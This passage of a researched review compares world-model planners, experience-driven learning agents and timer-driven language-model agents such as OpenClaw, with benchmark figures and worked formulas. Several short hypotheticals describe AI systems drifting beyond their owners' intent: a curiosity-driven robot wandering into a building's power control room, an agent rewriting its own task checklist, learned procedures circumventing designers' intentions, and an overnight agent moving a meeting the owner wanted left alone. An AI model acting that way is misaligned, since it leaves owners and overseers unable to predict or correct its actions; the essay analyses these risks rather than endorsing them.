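The second May paper, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), presents a test platform and compares several methods on two simulated tasks, Push-T (pushing a block into position) and Cube (handling cubes with a robot arm). The table covers four of the methods.

| Method | How it works | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | JEPA that learns from pixels, with planning | 94% | 72% |
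| DINO-WM | Planning on top of a frozen, pretrained image encoder | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | JEPA with extra penalties, with planning | 78% | 62% |
| GCBC | Imitation of expert recordings, no planning | 75% | 84% |

LeWorldModel's 94% is impressive for a model with about 15 million parameters. But on Cube, plain imitation beat both JEPAs and nearly matched DINO-WM, so planning isn't always worthwhile when good recordings exist.

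The results were much worse when the scene looked different. In a separate test, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of trials before any change, 6% when the background changed colour, and 12% when the object it controlled changed colour. DINO-WM's success rate fell less, but it started at only 20%. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) likewise found that planners built on pretrained encoders cope much better with new colours. Every model in the paper failed when objects changed shape, because a new shape also changes how an object moves when pushed.

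An operator couldn't rely on LeWorldModel's prediction error to decide when to stop the robot, because Maes and colleagues found that it barely distinguished the plans that failed from those that worked. *LeCuration* (2026) reports that the error does rise more when an object teleports than when only its appearance changes, which suggests that the model has learned some physics.

### Are language models a dead end?

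LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which is developing world models. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it from Paris. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Tech Times reported that, as of early June, it had about a dozen staff, no product and a research agenda measured in years. So far the best evidence for its approach comes from published research, much of it older than the company, such as the V-JEPA 2 experiments.

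Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. He argued this in his keynote at ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference, published in Chinese by 雷峰网 as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He accepted that AI can write code and win mathematics olympiads, but said intelligence means learning new tasks quickly. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas companies with billions of hours of driving data still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere. He advised his audience to stop working on language models.

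LeCun also compared the amount of data in text with the amount a child takes in through sight. All the public text on the internet is about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A child's two optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which adds up to about the same amount by the age of four. The published transcript says the child has been awake for 60,000 hours, which is longer than four years, but a realistic figure of about 16,000 hours does produce his total.

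Counting bytes greatly overstates how much there is to learn from vision, because successive moments are nearly identical. LeCun himself argues for JEPA on the grounds that a good model should discard most visual detail. The byte comparison is also only an objection to training on text alone, and today's leading models process images too.

LeCun's stronger claims, that language models can't truly reason or plan and "can't predict the consequences of their actions", don't fit the evidence of 2026, including the new mathematical proofs. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is even more relevant, because that test measures the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, which is how LeCun defines intelligence. Models have also improved at everyday reasoning about space and time, at least in text. SimpleBench tests this reasoning with trick questions, and the statement on its website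 that people outperform every model tested is now crossed out.

LeCun can fairly answer that games and written puzzles are much tidier than a kitchen, and the evidence supports him better here. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

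The best five models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. This suggests that the models can perceive images, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. People make visual mistakes too. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 items that people got right, but got at least 32 right that people missed.

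None of these tests involved a JEPA. They also mostly measure whether a model can read a picture, whereas LeCun's argument is about predicting what will happen next. A world model that fails when the background changes colour also has perceptual problems. So the evidence shows that language models are weak at vision, but not that JEPAs would do better.

Calling language models a "dead end" is too strong, partly because they combine well with learned world models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with about eight billion parameters, and the combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. LeCun may yet be right that language models alone won't produce a robot that can clear a table.

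### Where the planner's task comes from

V-JEPA 2-AC starts a run when a person supplies a photograph showing the goal. The photograph works like a prompt, and anyone who looked at it could name the task. The system chooses its own movements, but it does not start its own runs or choose its own tasks or goals. By these measures, it is less independent than the calendar agent that starts when a booking arrives. Assran and colleagues would like people to be able to state the goal in words, and the robot arm would then take prompts in the ordinary sense.

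LeCun's full architecture would go further, because its cycle repeats and a rise in intrinsic cost could start a run that nobody requested. For example, a low battery could send the robot to its charger. The configurator would also set subgoals, which would often be tasks the system chose itself. But the configurator is one of the parts that LeCun left undefined in 2022, and people performed its function in the robot experiments.

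People would still set the goals. Wang's slides describe behaviour driven by "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards, but "intrinsic" only means that the objectives are inside the machine. A designer writes these objectives, which could include curiosity, and fixes them so that training can't alter them. LeCun also bases his argument that such systems would be safe on this design.

The critic complicates this because it learns. If a delivery robot's critic came to overestimate the danger of lifts, the robot might permanently avoid the upper floors. That would be a minor goal that nobody specified, like a chess program's tendency to prolong won games, and inspecting the hard-wired cost wouldn't reveal it.

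## Systems that choose what to learn

V-JEPA 2-AC learned how a robot arm moves by training on recordings of people operating one. A system could instead choose which movements to try and then learn from the results.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton made the case for this in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that good human data is running out, and that it can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They proposed that future agents would learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the consequences, with rewards based on measurements of the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. An agent that helps someone get fitter might be rewarded based on that person's heart rate, sleep and step count.

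In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed give another reason for agents to keep learning after release. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has only a rough approximation of it and must keep adjusting that approximation to its current surroundings. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Before anyone could generate training data for it, experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators. That is true, but it also means that simulator training works where somebody can pay for the engineers.

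Language models already learn partly from experience. DeepSeek-R1 improved by attempting problems and getting rewards for correct answers, although people chose the problems. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton argued in June that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this. He makes a better point in the interview when he notes that the rules of mathematics and board games are known in advance. Choosing useful problems is harder when the agent also has to discover the rules of its world.

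### From features to plans

Sutton's design for such an agent is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill, meaning a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. OaK belongs to a twelve-step research programme that began with *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022). Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps that the agent would repeat continually. In the office delivery robot, they might go like this:

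1. **Feature construction.** The robot turns its camera images into useful numbers, one of which is high whenever it is beside a lift.
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making that number high.
3. **Option.** By trial and error, it learns a skill for getting to the lift.
4. **Model.** It learns what the skill leads to, for instance that it takes about 40 seconds and ends at the lift door.
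5. **Planning.** It plans with whole skills, such as "go to the lift, ride to the fourth floor, find Ana's door", instead of thousands of motor commands.

The second step needs a rule for which subtasks are worth posing. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the agent should keep collecting its ordinary reward during a subtask, and then get an extra payoff that depends on the state *s* where it stops:

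$$z^i(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\overline{w}^i - w_i)\, x_i(s)$$

Here v̂(s) is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from state s, and x_i(s) measures how strongly feature *i* is present. The weight w_i is what the feature currently adds to the estimate, and w̄^i is one of the highest values w_i has had.

Suppose being beside the lift adds 0.9 when the robot has parcels for upstairs, but 0.1 today, when it has none. If the estimated value at the lift is now 0.5, the value of stopping there is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 1.3. So the robot has a reason to practise reaching the lift on a day when it doesn't need to go there.

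Sutton and colleagues used a grid with two rooms and a hallway between them to illustrate why subtasks should keep the ordinary reward. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal in the far room and loses a point for each step in an area on the direct route to the hallway. An agent trained only to reach the hallway learns to walk straight through the penalty area, while one whose subtask also counts the points learns to go around it. A planner with an accurate model of the detour skill found the best route much faster than one that used only single steps, but planning with the shortest-path skill was slower than using single steps alone.

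That paper covers subtasks, skills, models and planning, but its steps ran one after another, and the hallway feature was provided from the start. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents the newest system, Wayfarer, which does better on features and skills. The agent learns features from a game's pixels as it plays. It looks for features that change slowly, since these tend to mark large-scale differences such as which part of the map the player is in. Each feature yields two skills, one for raising it and one for lowering it. A separate network learns when to use a skill and when to make an ordinary move.

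On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer set the record for agents that learn from a single stream of play, with the same settings throughout. The biggest gains were in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. But Wayfarer doesn't learn models of what its skills lead to, so it can't plan as OaK would.

Sutton says in the interview that no system in the field has learned a model and then planned with it. That claim is too broad, because V-JEPA 2-AC does this. Javed immediately narrows it to models built on "self-discovered abstractions", which is much easier to defend. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the result of one short movement at a time, whereas OaK needs predictions about skills that the agent invented.

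### Networks that stop learning

OaK also assumes that a neural network can keep learning for as long as it runs. Present networks have trouble with this, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, where training a network on something new damages what it learned earlier. A company can limit the damage by collecting data from many users and training on it in one large batch, which is how the programming company Cursor updates its autocomplete model, according to Javed. A single robot can't do this because it has only its own stream of experience.

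Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Sutton thinks a network's initial random weights give it a variety of features to build on, and training gradually uses up that variety. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, published in *Nature* in 2024, trains the network in the usual way but keeps adding a few units with fresh random weights.

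To prevent forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, which the system would also learn. Most weights would barely change in response to a new example, so old knowledge would survive. He calls forgetting "totally curable". However, Javed says developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He also expects the new approach to perform worse before it performs better. Sutton and Javed hope to get the pieces working together in the next couple of years, so continual learning at that scale is still a research aim. Success would create a problem for testers, because a system that passed a test in March might behave differently by June.

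### A reward for curiosity

An agent that gets points only for opening a distant door may never open it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. The usual solution is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent computes for itself and adds to the external reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \lambda\, b(s_t)$$

The bonus b is high when the state s_t is surprising, and λ sets how much surprise counts. A state can be surprising because the agent predicted it wrongly or because the agent has rarely seen anything similar. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) sets λ to 0.01 and uses a bonus of roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met similar states. The first visit therefore adds about 0.01 to the reward, and the hundredth adds about 0.001.

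Their agent also turns surprises into skills. When novelty jumps well above its running average, the agent compares the most novel moment with duller moments nearby and works out which parts of the image made it more novel. Its subgoal is then to reproduce just those parts. A skill for getting a key, for example, shouldn't depend on where everything else on the screen is. On three exploration problems, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent outperformed agents without skills and a version whose subgoals covered the whole image.

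Curiosity of this kind has a well-known flaw. If the delivery robot passes a television showing static, it can collect the bonus forever by watching, because nobody can predict the next frame and the robot's prediction error stays high. Counting visits doesn't necessarily help, since every frame of static is new unless the counter treats similar frames as the same.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early theorist of artificial curiosity, proposed rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of the error itself. With some made-up error figures, the difference looks like this:

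| What the robot looks at | Error before | Error now | Bonus for error | Bonus for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar lift | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The robot goes to the television under the first bonus and to the lift under the second. But improvement is hard to measure over short periods, and a difficult subject can look like random noise until the agent starts to make progress.

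Another fix is to ignore whatever the agent can't influence. Wayfarer searches for slowly changing features, so it could easily settle on a countdown timer or passing traffic and then reward a skill for changes the skill didn't cause. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the feature network to infer which actions the agent took from what it saw before and after. A timer doesn't help predict those actions, so this training does little to encourage the network to represent it. The method wouldn't help a robot that had the television's remote control, because the robot can change the channel.

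### Active inference and AXIOM

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a single quantity for reaching preferred outcomes and for gaining information. The agent picks the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, which in simplified form is:

$$G(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau}\big(\text{utility}_\tau + \text{information gain}_\tau\big)$$

Utility is the expected log probability of the outcome under the agent's preferences, so it is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change. Television static shouldn't attract such an agent for long, because once the agent believes the picture is random, another random frame doesn't change its beliefs.

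Suppose the robot has a familiar route with a utility of −0.1 and nothing left to learn, and a new route with a utility of −0.5 and an expected information gain of 0.6. The familiar route scores 0.1 and the new one scores −0.1, so the robot explores. After a few trips, the information gain on the new route drops to 0.05, which raises its score to 0.45, and the robot goes back to the familiar route. A designer has to specify which outcomes the robot prefers, but doesn't have to set λ or tell the robot when to stop exploring.

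In *AXIOM* (2025), researchers at the company VERSES and several universities tested an agent built on this principle. The agent divides each frame into objects, sorts their motion into types such as falling or bouncing, and learns which collisions lead to reward, all without a neural network. It adds a new category when the existing ones can't explain something, and regularly merges redundant ones.

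The team compared AXIOM with two strong neural agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game, and the scores below are averages of ten attempts. The last column shows AXIOM's scores without the information-gain term.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
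| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, some by a huge margin, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. The paper says it did at least as well as both in every game, but its average score was lower than both rivals' in Cross and Drive. The team also designed the games, using single-coloured objects that suit AXIOM's way of dividing up a scene. The rivals improved with more training.

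The last column is awkward for the theory because removing information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between attempts. The team explains that curiosity led AXIOM into states that were informative but lowered its score. AXIOM's speed therefore seems to come mainly from the assumptions about objects that its designers built in, which they list as a limitation. These are good results for learning quickly from little data, but they don't support the idea that AXIOM learned quickly because it chose its own experience.

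### Experience that a model chose

Induction Labs tested that idea more directly. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model explored a computer terminal, where a user types commands and the machine responds in text. The exploration method, "intrinsic discovery", produced up to five times more diverse states. The lab trained a world model of the terminal on the resulting data, using no human-supervised data in that stage. This world model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, a test the lab had kept out of training.

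This is promising, because a terminal is a useful environment with far more possible states than an Atari game. But the qualification "in that stage" matters, because human data may have been used in other stages. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general-purpose model, older than GPT-6 Astra, and a specialist may beat it at predicting terminals for many reasons. Measuring how much the choosing contributed would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on experience it chose and the other on an equal amount of random or human-chosen experience. Diversity alone isn't enough, because typing random characters also produces many different error messages.

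Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a much bolder plan. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describe a "superlearner" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that would discover all its knowledge through experience, without pre-training. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and has since hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power.

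Sutton and Javed left another AI company, Keen Technologies, to found Oak Lab. The lab hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The founders want the agent to have a trillion parameters, but Javed admits that just storing that many would probably take more than 20 watts with current memory technology. The best evidence for either company's approach still comes from earlier or outside work, such as Silver's game-playing systems at DeepMind and the University of Alberta's Wayfarer.

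### How close is this to a self-chosen goal?

Every reward-respecting subtask includes the designer's reward, and the weight on each feature is an estimate of how much of that reward the feature can lead to. The delivery robot's programmers may never have thought about lifts, so the robot chose for itself the task of practising the route to one. But it chose that task because lifts have helped it deliver parcels, which is a goal somebody else set.

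Wayfarer's skills are a little more independent. Each is rewarded for changing a learned feature, regardless of the effect on the score, and no designer decided what the features would represent. Still, the main network learns to use a skill when it predicts that the skill will raise the score, so the skills still serve the designer's goal. Subtasks like these can also be hazardous. The agent in the two-room grid walked through the penalty area because its subtask left out the penalties. Even if the main objective is flawless, a designer who penalises a robot for entering a laboratory would have to make sure that the penalty also applies while the robot practises its skills.

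An agent with no external reward, only a bonus for improving its predictions, comes closest to choosing its own goals. If it spent a year studying lifts, nobody would have told it to, but it would be studying them in order to learn, which is the goal its designer gave it. Riding lifts would become a self-chosen goal only if the agent kept doing it after it had nothing left to learn and the bonus had gone. The Wayfarer and AXIOM experiments measured how well the agents played, not whether they chose their own goals.

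The label may matter less to the robot's owner than how hard it is to predict the robot's behavior from its goal. She can make a fair guess at where the robot will be at three in the morning if its goal is to deliver parcels, but if its goal is to learn as much as possible, it could be in the lobby, the archive or the room that controls the building's power.

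## Language models given memory, a timer and a control loop

A language model can also work without a person prompting it, and it needs much less machinery than a robot that rewards itself for learning. The program around the model needs a timer, stored text and a way to act. OpenClaw, an assistant that people reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, has all three. Zhang and colleagues name an era after it, in which agents keep their files, tools and records from one job to the next.

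### One night on a timer

OpenClaw's timer, the heartbeat, goes off every 30 minutes by default. Suppose the owner of the clash-prone calendar runs her agent on OpenClaw. A text file, HEARTBEAT.md, lists two jobs: check the calendar for clashes every hour and look for urgent email every two hours. She has changed two settings. Alerts go to the chat app she used last, because by default the program sends none. Each heartbeat also starts a fresh session, which cuts the input from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. Her night might go like this:

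1. **23:00.** The timer goes off, and the calendar check is due. The program assembles an input from the agent's general instructions, its long-term memory file, the due job and a standard message. The message tells the model to follow the file strictly, not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The model requests the list of appointments, the program fetches it, and there are no clashes. The model outputs HEARTBEAT_OK. The program discards this reply and saves the time of the check.
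2. **23:30.** The timer goes off, but neither job is due, so the program doesn't call the model at all.
3. **02:00.** A colleague in Singapore has booked a call that overlaps Thursday's dentist appointment. The model requests the list, then asks for the call to move to a free slot. The program moves it, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. The next output is a short note about the change, and the program sends it to the owner's phone.
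4. **03:00.** A second timer starts a sweep of the agent's memory.
5. **07:30.** The owner reads the note and replies that calls with Singapore should stay where they are.

The model received a prompt every time it ran. The program wrote the prompt and, according to OpenClaw, sent it "verbatim as the user message", in place of a message from the owner. But nobody asked for the two o'clock run, so the system as a whole started it.

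The checklist file determines how far the agent chooses its own tasks. A line such as "Check the calendar for clashes" sets the task. If the file is missing, the program still runs the model, which decides what to do, if anything. If the file exists but is empty, the program skips the run to save money. The owner can also add a line telling the agent to rewrite the checklist whenever it goes out of date. The agent would then be writing part of its own future prompts, and the owner could no longer predict its tasks from what she wrote.

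The memory sweep has three phases, which OpenClaw's *Dreaming* compares to sleep. The light phase collects recent notes and conversations and removes duplicates. The REM phase looks for recurring themes. Only the deep phase can change the long-term memory file. It scores each candidate on six measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| How relevant the entry was when the agent retrieved it | 0.30 |
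| How often it came up | 0.24 |
| How many different searches found it | 0.15 |
| How recent it is | 0.15 |
| Whether it recurred over several days | 0.10 |
| How many concepts it touches on | 0.06 |

Candidates that pass go to a language model, which decides whether to add each one, merge it with an existing entry or replace an old one. The program rejects any rewrite that would delete more than a quarter of the existing entries and keeps a copy of the previous version. The sweep changes text, not the model's weights.

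### From rules to prompts

This loop resembles Soar's, and in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues explain why. Early rule systems worked on strings of symbols. A rule might turn XYZ into XWZ, for instance. A language model does something similar when it continues a text X with some further text Y:

$$X \rightarrow X\,Y_i \quad \text{with probability } P(Y_i \mid X)$$

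Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a probabilistic rule system. A set of rules doesn't determine which rule to apply next, so Newell and his successors added memories and a decision cycle. Sumers and colleagues suggest doing the same for language models. Nobody has to write a language model's rules or express the world in logic, but people can't read its billions of weights as they can read if-then rules.

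Their framework, CoALA, describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and the way it makes decisions. The overnight assistant fits it like this:

| Part | In Soar | In the overnight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Triples that describe the current situation and goals | The record from which the program builds each prompt |
| Episodic memory | A snapshot after every decision | Saved conversations and daily notes |
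| Semantic memory | Stored facts | The long-term memory file |
| Procedural memory | If-then rules | The model's weights and the program's code |
| Internal actions | Looking things up, working in a substate | Retrieving notes, reasoning in text, writing to memory |
| External actions | Motor commands | Moving a call, messaging the owner |

In each CoALA cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. Many language agents skip the evaluation and selection steps. ReAct, a 2022 design that alternates reasoning with action, proposes a single action and takes it. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, proposes several and scores them before choosing. The overnight assistant works like ReAct. Its loop doesn't require it to compare moving the call with moving the dentist appointment, although the model may do so in the text it generates.

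CoALA also treats some kinds of learning as more dangerous than others. A wrong fact in semantic memory may lead to a bad decision, but a change to procedural memory can introduce bugs into everything the agent does, or let it get around its designers' intentions. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that learned new procedures for making decisions.

The framework has been useful for comparing agents. But almost any program with a memory and a loop would fit it, so the agents' good fit is weak evidence that ideas from cognitive architectures improve them.

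### Two designs that go further

OpenClaw's heartbeat sends much the same message each time. Su (2026), in *Simulating Human Cognition*, proposes a scheduler that would choose a kind of thinking, such as planning, criticising, recalling or "dreaming", at each heartbeat. It would learn from records of which choices had worked. In dream mode, the agent would compress its memories and replay past events with different decisions. It would also look for gaps in its abilities, and might set itself the task of improving at a certain type of problem.

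Su tested only the scheduling, without a language-model agent. A program generated 1,800 days of artificial data, assigning each hour one of six activities, such as carrying out a task, recalling the past or resting. A small neural network received three days of data and predicted the fourth. Over 270 test days, its predictions included all six activities, in almost as varied a mix as the generated data (an entropy of 2.31 bits, against 2.35). It also correctly predicted 78.3% of the hours devoted to the two rarest activities. Entropy doesn't measure whether the timing was right, because shuffling the hours would leave it unchanged.

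Su then added a seventh activity, which could occur only around midday on hot, sunny days, and retrained the network. On the sample day in the paper, the network scheduled it for four in the afternoon. These experiments show that a network can roughly imitate a schedule that another program wrote, but not that any schedule makes an agent better at anything, so they don't support Su's conclusion that the heartbeat "significantly enhances autonomy and resilience".

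Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, starts from a theory of consciousness instead. According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the mind is like a theatre in which many specialised processes sit in the dark. Whatever is in the spotlight becomes available to all of them at once. Shang gives the parts to separate language-model agents, which work in a repeating cycle:

1. An attention agent searches long-term memory for anything relevant to the current situation.
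2. A generator proposes several different thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5.
3. A "meta" agent picks the winner and decides whether to respond or think more.
4. The program adds the winning thought to the shared memory, which every agent receives in the next cycle.

Language models that talk only to one another tend to end up agreeing and repeating themselves. To prevent this, Shang adds an "intrinsic drive" that raises the generator's temperature, the setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to appear. The program groups earlier thoughts into K clusters by meaning and estimates the probability p_k that the latest thought belongs to cluster k. It then computes the entropy H and the temperature T:

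$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k \qquad\qquad T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha\, e^{-\beta H}$$

Suppose the base temperature is 0.7, α is 0.6 and β is 2. A thought halfway between two clusters has an entropy of 0.69, so the temperature is 0.85. A thought entirely inside one cluster has an entropy of 0, so the temperature is 1.3.

But the formula measures how clearly the latest thought belongs to one cluster, which isn't quite the same as repetition. An agent that moved quickly from one well-defined subject to another would also score near zero, and the program would make its thinking more random even though it wasn't repeating itself. An experiment might show how much this matters, but Shang reports none.

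The published algorithm for Shang's design also waits for an external trigger before its first cycle and again after every response, so the system can think at any length about a topic a user raises but can't raise one itself. It waits even though Shang criticizes language models for staying dormant until somebody prompts them, and gives the system an opening memory of a quiet library in the evening, with the line "I have no particular task right now". OpenClaw's simple timer does more to start runs than Shang's drive does.

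### What modern agents took from older ones

Fan and Lan include Shang's design in their July 2026 review. They rate how deeply a modern system implements an older mechanism on a scale from D0 to D4:

| Level | What the modern system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | A feature called "reflection" |
| D1 | A similar function that a program can call | A command for storing memories |
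| D2 | Explicit parts that hold the same kind of information | A stored record of an intention |
| D3 | A trigger that makes the mechanism act | KnowNo, a robot planner that asks for help when it is unsure |
| D4 | Results that change how the mechanism acts in future | AgeMem, which learns from outcomes how to manage its memory |

For six of the ten older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, at least one modern system reaches D4 on some mechanism. For belief-desire-intention agents and two others, the highest level reached is D3. Hearsay-II, in which specialised programs took turns improving a shared partial solution, has the lowest score. It gets a D2 because modern agents share messages, but Fan and Lan found none that picks the next contributor by how promising the partial solution looks.

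Each score is for one mechanism, as implemented in the best system Fan and Lan found. The scores are based on how a system works, not how well it performs, so Shang's untested design gets a D3 for sending its winning thought to every agent.

Most of the gaps are in how the mechanisms connect, and Fan and Lan list five missing combinations. The last column gives an example of what each might do for a calendar agent.

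| Missing combination | Older source | What a calendar agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the agent recalls a fact, how long that takes and how useful it will be | ACT-R | Leave a fact out of the prompt because finding it costs more than it helps |
| A specific type of failure, a protected workspace and a reusable solution | Soar | Work out a rejected booking on a copy of the calendar and save the answer as a rule |
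| Competition for a small shared workspace, a broadcast of the winner and learning from the result | LIDA, an architecture based on global workspace theory | Let an urgent email displace the routine check, and learn whether that helped |
| A lasting intention, conditions for reconsidering it and the power to change methods | Belief-desire-intention agents and MIDCA, which monitors its own reasoning | Keep "no clashes" as the goal but switch from moving meetings to asking people |
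| One estimate of uncertainty that governs effort, interruption and stopping | EPIC and Sigma | Check a doubtful move more carefully, and stop if it stays doubtful |

Fan and Lan think the connections are missing partly because developers build memory, tools and scheduling as separate, replaceable parts. A memory system can't interrupt a scheduler that wasn't built to take input from it. Most language agents also store their plans and lessons as ordinary text, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it in a later run. Researchers usually test one part at a time, so they count better recall as an improvement whether or not the agent also stops when it should.

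The list may shrink quickly, since it had a sixth entry, about choosing among learned skills, until Fan and Lan found that a system called GraSP already did all of it. GraSP picks skills according to their past success, checks every step, tries limited repairs and makes a new plan if those fail. Fan and Lan don't claim that the five remaining combinations would improve an agent. They propose experiments, not yet run, that would add one combination at a time while holding the model, tools and budget fixed.

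### How good the agents are at real work

Performance has risen quickly without these combinations. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

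The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's tasks instead require a model to find out the context and use tools as an employee would. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that there were 11 tasks in October, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when staff graded their work.

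Hong (2026) reports the November results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models worked at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

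The two sets of results are reasonably consistent, because much of an employee's job is working out what needs to be done, which the brief for a freelance project usually specifies.

Neither test measures what the overnight assistant does, because in both, a person assigned the task. An agent on a timer also has to notice when something needs doing, and leave things alone when nothing does. An agent that does excellent freelance work could still wake its owner at two in the morning about a meeting she had double-booked on purpose. A fair test would run for several weeks of heartbeats and count the problems the agent missed and the times it interfered needlessly.

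### Does the contrast survive?

Voss complained that language models lack initiative and can't learn on the job. On one reading of the evidence, his alternative is no longer necessary. A timer and a text file were enough to give the models initiative. Zhang and colleagues argue that a persistent workspace and a stock of reusable procedures turn chatbot conversations into lasting work, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Neither Voss's system nor LeCun's planners have produced comparable results. If some of Fan and Lan's missing combinations turn out to be valuable, programmers can add them to the loop.

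On the other reading, most of this is right, but "alternative" is the wrong word. OpenClaw's heartbeat, memory files and nightly sweep fit Newell's definition of an architecture, so on this reading the loop is itself a cognitive architecture with a generative model inside it, not a replacement for one. The remaining difference is in learning, because the model's weights stay the same however many nights the assistant spends resolving clashes.

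The memory sweep doesn't fully make up for this, because OpenClaw takes lasting memories from conversations with people and leaves out the transcripts of heartbeat runs. The sweep can learn from the owner's reply at half past seven, but not from the transcript of what the agent did at two. The agent could get around this by writing itself a note. The exclusion is probably wise, since it makes it harder for an agent to treat its own unchecked decisions as established facts, but it also means that the assistant learns least from the work it starts itself.

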